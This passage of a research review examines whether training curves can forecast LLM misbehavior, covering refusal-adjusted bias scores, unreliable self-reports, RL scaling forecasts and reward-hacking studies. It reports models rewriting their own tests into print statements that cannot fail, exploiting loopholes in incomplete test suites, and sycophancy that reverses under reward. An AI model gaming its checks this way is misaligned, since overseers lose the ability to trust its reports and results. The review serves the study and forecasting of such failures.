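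Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports refusals and stereotyping separately. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose between people from different groups, it refused 22.9% of the prompts and chose the stereotypical option in every answer it gave. If refusals had been counted as fair answers, its overall stereotyping score would have been about 77%.

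Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training suppresses bias mainly on tasks that look like bias tests. This result only weakly supports that view, because the same model stereotyped much less (57%) on a sentence-completion task that they consider less obviously a bias test. Dropping refusals also makes points on a training curve harder to compare, since later checkpoints may answer different prompts. Comparing only the prompts that every checkpoint answers would avoid this, though it might leave out the most revealing ones.

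Answer format can have a similar effect. In the OLMo 3 tracing study, the share of responses with readable reasoning rose from 0% to 68% during pretraining. If a constant 1.2% of those responses mention a test, the rate over all responses rises from 0.12% when 10% have readable reasoning to 0.82% when 68% do. This apparent, nearly sevenfold increase would come entirely from the model learning the format. The study therefore reports the rate both over all responses and over only those with readable reasoning.

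### Self-reports and conduct

Some evaluations ask a model to describe itself, often through multiple-choice questions. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers were more stable.

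These self-descriptions predicted behavior poorly. Across 12 tuned models and several behavioral tasks, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in humans, which is about what chance would produce. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had no significant effect on sycophancy. A curve of questionnaire scores could therefore rise without a matching change in behavior, although Han and colleagues did not run the behavioral tasks on the pretrained models.

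In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations. When the models had only a description of each situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behavior. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pushback, whatever the subject, but it sometimes did.

Two changes to the questions raised the correlation slightly. Asking about AI agents in general raised it to 0.16 and removed most of the tendency to understate harmful behavior. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior raised it to 0.22. When models were shown the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24, and it rose to 0.28 when those questions were asked about AI agents in general. The answers seem to reflect what models have learned about AI assistants as a group, so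 they are poor evidence of how one checkpoint differs from the next.

A better correction is to observe what the model does. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into situations where a user asks for advice. Each of 25 models answered in its own words, and an AI judge matched each answer to one of two actions. The judge agreed with the researchers on all 100 answers they checked. Models often described themselves as cautious but recommended impulsive actions. However, the researchers instructed the models to commit to one action, so the test would miss any change in how readily a model hedges, which preference training might also affect.

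## Do the curves predict what more intensive reinforcement learning will do?

Researchers have predicted reward or test accuracy in longer reinforcement learning runs fairly accurately when the training stayed the same. Misbehavior is harder to predict because it can become rarer for a while and then more common under the same reward. A preference-training curve is even less reliable for predicting the effects of a different kind of training, such as a long RLVR run in which the model works as an agent, writing and running programs.

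### More of the same training

Gao and colleagues ran one of the cleanest tests of extrapolation. They settled on their best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, before running an experiment with N up to 60,000. The formula correctly predicted the gold reward in that experiment.

The step from 1,000 to 60,000 samples was smaller than it sounds, because it raises the KL from about 6 nats to 10, and the formula depends on the square root of KL, which grows by only 30%. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, however, and curves fitted at low KL gave values that were too low at high KL. They also advise caution about extrapolating their results. Their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the formulas may fail for models that are.

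*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tested forecasts for RLVR on a much larger scale. Its researchers held 1,000 math problems out of training and measured the pass rate on them, meaning the share of correct answers, every 100 steps. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 40% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 2,000 GPU-hours and B at 1. It reaches 50% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 8,000 and 58% after 18,000.

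The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. The results up to 100,000 GPU-hours followed the extended curve closely. A forecast for a larger model, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, was also accurate.

These forecasts work under certain conditions. The researchers usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including them made it less stable. Training with some settings became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve fitted to the early part of a run would not predict. The ceiling, A, also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer responses slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, so a recipe that looks worse early on can end up better.

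The longest of these forecasts extends to a little under three times the compute used to fit the curve. Developers sometimes increase compute by much more from one model to the next. The same paper cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3.

### Equally good fits, different forecasts

Even a nearly perfect fit may not settle what happens next. The main rival to the S-shaped curve is a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

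R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C / C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Near its midpoint, the S-shaped curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis, so the two formulas give nearly the same values there. The table compares them for a model that can gain at most 20 points, with B = 1 and a line that touches the S-shaped curve at its midpoint.

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Gain, S-shaped curve | Gain, straight line |
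|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| 16 | 18.8 | 23.9 |

Between half and twice C_mid, the formulas differ by less than 0.2 points, which is too little for most benchmarks to detect. At 16 times C_mid, they differ by 5 points, and the line is above the ceiling.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real training. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 math problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both formulas fitted the results up to step 200 very well, with an average R² above 0.99. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

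The math-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run leveled off, so the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better and the line increasingly overestimated it. Making coding problems about a tenth of the data apparently changed which formula predicted better, but each mix had only one run, so chance may explain some of the difference. Forecasts were more reliable for math than for coding and planning, and single benchmarks were harder to predict than the average.

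Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both formulas fit well. They prove that, in a simplified model of how reinforcement learning shifts a model's choice of reasoning strategy, both formulas closely approximate the same process over a limited range. A good fit within that range is therefore little evidence that either formula holds outside it.

### From reward to misbehavior

These forecasts all concern reward or accuracy, and their success doesn't automatically extend to misbehavior. By the covariance result given earlier, the slope of the ideal policy's average proxy reward is the variance of that reward, which cannot be negative. A forecaster therefore knows in advance that average proxy reward will rise or stay flat as optimization gets stronger. But a behavior such as sycophancy can switch between rising and falling, because its covariance with the reward can change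 sign.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a few responses with very high rewards are enough to cause such a reversal. Suppose that half of a model's responses agree with a user's false belief and half correct it. Every correcting response gets a reward of 1. Most agreeing responses get 0, but 5% of them, perhaps the most charming, get 4.

| t | Average reward | Share that agree | Share that agree and earn 4 |
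|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 46% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 2.13 | 58% | 43% |
| 2 | 3.84 | 95% | 95% |

At first, agreement falls because agreeing responses earn only 0.2 on average. A forecaster who measured this gap of 0.8 and assumed it applied to every response would predict 17% agreement at t = 2, but the actual share is 95%. The average reward rises throughout and shows no sign of the reversal.

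Best-of-N is even more misleading at small N. The share of selected responses that agree is 1 − 0.975^N + 0.475^N, which falls from 50% at N = 1 to 15% at N = 4, then rises to 56% at N = 32 and 96% at N = 128. If an experiment stopped at N = 4, the reward model would seem to discourage agreement.

When the exceptions are rarer, agreement declines for longer before it reverses. If only one response in 10,000 both agreed and earned 4, agreement would fall to 17% before rising, and would not return to 50% until t was about 2.8. A researcher who scored 128 sampled responses in advance would have a 99% chance of missing these exceptions.

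To extend a curve for misbehavior with any confidence, a researcher would therefore need to know how the behavior relates to reward both on average and among the rare, highest-scoring responses. The last column of the table suggests another approach, which is to count the high-reward kind of agreement separately. This kind grows from the beginning, so a researcher who tracked it would be able to anticipate the problem, but they would first have to know which kind of agreement to count.

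Accuracy on the training task doesn't always predict accuracy on other tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that in some runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out training problems was still rising. Cheng and colleagues found that training on the same math problems moved the performance of Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many tasks outside math. If progress in math doesn't reliably predict performance on other reasoning tasks, it is unlikely to predict sycophancy.

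### A different kind of training

A forecast from preference training to long RLVR runs on agent tasks has to hold across larger changes in training. The reward comes from a program instead of a model of human judgments, the prompts are different, and developers often drop the KL penalty. The policy may also be able to take new actions, such as editing files, running commands and, if the developers have made a mistake, changing the tests that determine its reward. A curve for sycophancy in conversation contains no information about how often a model would change those tests.

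Even for sycophancy, the later stage can depart from the trend. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test barely rose during DPO, then rose by nearly 12 points during RLVR.

The main new risk is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares how often released models exploit flaws in tasks that involve tools. Models whose later training was mainly extended reinforcement learning, such as o1, o3 and R1-Zero, did so more often. Rates were near zero for models such as GPT-4o and the Claude 4.5 series, whose developers combined reinforcement learning with broader training for safety and helpfulness. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in developer, data and starting model.

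Such forecasts also depend on the choice of test. In the same benchmark, exploits generally became more common as the length of the task chain increased from two to seven, with a sharp jump at five, and the increase was steeper in the models trained mainly with reinforcement learning. A test of short tasks could therefore miss most of the problem. A low score can also mislead because models may reason more about tests and oversight as reinforcement learning continues.

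### A fall followed by a takeover

Reward hacking can reverse direction during a single run, much as agreement does in the worked example. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Wu and Tang deliberately gave the models permission to rewrite the test function but never suggested doing so.

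From the start, the models tried to rewrite the tests. For roughly the first 10 steps, most attempts failed because the new tests still checked the answers and the models' solutions didn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models made fewer such attempts and mostly tried to solve the problems. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and successful hacking dominated the rest of training.

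Judging by the attempts up to step 25, hacking seemed to be disappearing, but the trend then reversed. The same three phases appeared in both models with each of five random seeds, so the reversal wasn't a fluke.

Wu and Tang think hacking returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and hacking returned sooner in both models as they lowered the limit. This is fairly strong evidence for their explanation, because the limit directly changed how much reward honest solutions earned. The difficulty of the problems can therefore determine whether the curve reverses.

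Developers would not normally let a model edit its own tests, and the researchers don't present the setup as typical. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a falling rate of misbehavior will keep falling.

### Signs that come before open hacking

One alternative to extending a curve is to look for changes in the model that come before the misbehavior. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such changes in models trained on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three known loopholes. One let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, including the right answer. The gold reward came from a complete set of tests that was not used in the main training run.

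The main results come from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones. Hacks reached 25% of solutions at about step 164, which the researchers treat as the start of sustained hacking, and eventually leveled off near 65%.

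At each checkpoint, they also showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it used. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 5. The model became able to answer the three questions in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The overall warning score is the share of known hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. This score passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

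The warning score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate could. Among 200 checkpoints from before the onset, those with less than 5% hacking but a high score averaged 37% hacking 20 steps later, compared with 25% for those with 15% to 30% hacking but a low score.

The 40-step lead depends on the 35% threshold, which the researchers chose after seeing the runs. They report the same order of events for nearby thresholds, but a developer would have to choose one before a new run. The pass rate on the complete tests might also have worked as a simpler signal. It began to fall near step 100, so a developer with those tests would have had some warning without questioning the model.

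A high warning score also doesn't mean that the model will hack under every reward. At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copy with a corrected reward based on the complete tests. Within 20 steps, hacking fell from 40% to 6%, and later to 3%, but the warning score stayed near 73%.

But when the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The hack rate was similarly low early in the original run and at the end of the corrected training, even though the second model was much quicker to exploit a flawed reward. The warning score distinguished the two models, which is a good reason to measure what a model has learned as well as how often it misbehaves.

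The method has only been shown to work on programming tasks with loopholes that the researchers knew about, and it needs a collection of hacks to question the model about. Reading the reasoning that the model wrote while solving the problems missed about a third of the knowledge of loopholes that direct questions revealed.

Wu and Tang found a different internal signal, a pattern of activity associated with taking shortcuts. It separated hacks from other solutions very well, but it rose at the same time as hacking, so there is better evidence that it can detect hacking than that it can predict it.

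### Forecasts from smaller runs

The reversal in Wu and Tang's experiment looked similar from seed to seed, so earlier runs would have predicted it better than the first 25 steps of a new run. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a forecasting method on this idea in *SimHack*. They try to predict the first step at which at least half of a model's solutions are hacks, using only smaller runs and sample solutions from the new model before training.

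Their simulator doesn't represent the neural network at all. For each training problem, it keeps the probabilities that the next solution will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of solutions and updates the probabilities. In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α · (current probabilities) + β

The numbers α and β depend on what happened in the batch. While α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, β can introduce a behavior on a problem where its probability was zero, which multiplication alone cannot do. A successful hack on one problem can also make hacks more likely on others. The researchers learn these rules from real runs, then simulate a new run many times to get a range of possible onset steps.

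To test the method, they fitted it to 10 runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for eight training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. They compared the predictions with repeated real runs of each recipe:

| Source of the forecast | Error in the typical onset step | Correlation with the true order of recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation from small runs | 11.3% | 0.85 |
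| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Simulations estimated the onset better than real runs did because the onset varies too much between repeated runs for five to give a good estimate. The simulator can draw on data from many problems and recipes. Its advantage nearly disappeared for estimates of an unusually early onset, and those estimates may matter more to a cautious developer.

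The starting hack rate was a poor predictor of when a model would reach the halfway point. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to get there, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. Making more attempts per problem and ordering the problems from easy to hard both made hacking happen earlier. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems, which let them train for 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

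This is probably the strongest evidence that researchers can forecast the onset of misbehavior in reinforcement learning, but the forecast is narrow. The small runs must use the same environment and pool of problems as the large one. The simulator can only learn about hacks that occur in the small runs, so it could not predict a new exploit that only the larger model can find. It also could not use a preference-training curve, because that curve contains no information about how hacks spread in a programming environment.

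### Forecasts from the training data

A developer might instead want to predict misbehavior before running any training on a dataset. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of more than 5,000 such predictions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The task is to predict whether SFT on a dataset would make a failure more common in a given model, both significantly and by more than harmless data would. They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions.

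Their own forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often the failure appeared in earlier training experiments
- how consistently the dataset encourages that failure, as judged by an AI model that searches through it
- how strongly the dataset encourages any of the 16 failures
- how often the model already shows the failure before training.

A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula for probabilities, turns these into a forecast. The researchers tested it on the five most capable models and on datasets they had not used to build it.

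Given one case in which a failure increased and one in which it didn't, the forecaster ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading AI models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored 48% to 65%. Models asked to predict the effect on themselves scored 45%.

The forecaster's probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.134. Failures increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would have had an error of about 0.17, which makes the forecaster a modest improvement. On a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, it was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate for both outcomes, then at the original 22% rate it would flag about 39 of every 100 cases, and failures would increase in only about 15 of those. The forecaster could help people choose which datasets to inspect more closely, but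 it isn't accurate enough to establish that a dataset is safe.

The results also depend on how the researchers measured failure. When they used the forecaster to help remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the trained models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations.

Chen and colleagues tested only SFT, on datasets of 1,000 examples. Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast this way because the policy generates its own responses during training, so most of the data doesn't exist beforehand. A forecaster would have to infer from the prompts and the reward what the policy is likely to learn. DPO has a fixed dataset, but an AI model checking it for harmful patterns could easily miss a tendency spread thinly across the examples, as sycophancy was in OLMo 3's DPO data.

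Blank and colleagues found a link between two teachers' sycophancy rates and the student's, which is the most promising basis so far for a data-based forecast of the effects of preference training. A developer can measure the teachers' rates in advance. But the researchers found the link in models they had already trained. A stricter test would be to publish predictions for new pairs of teachers before training on them.
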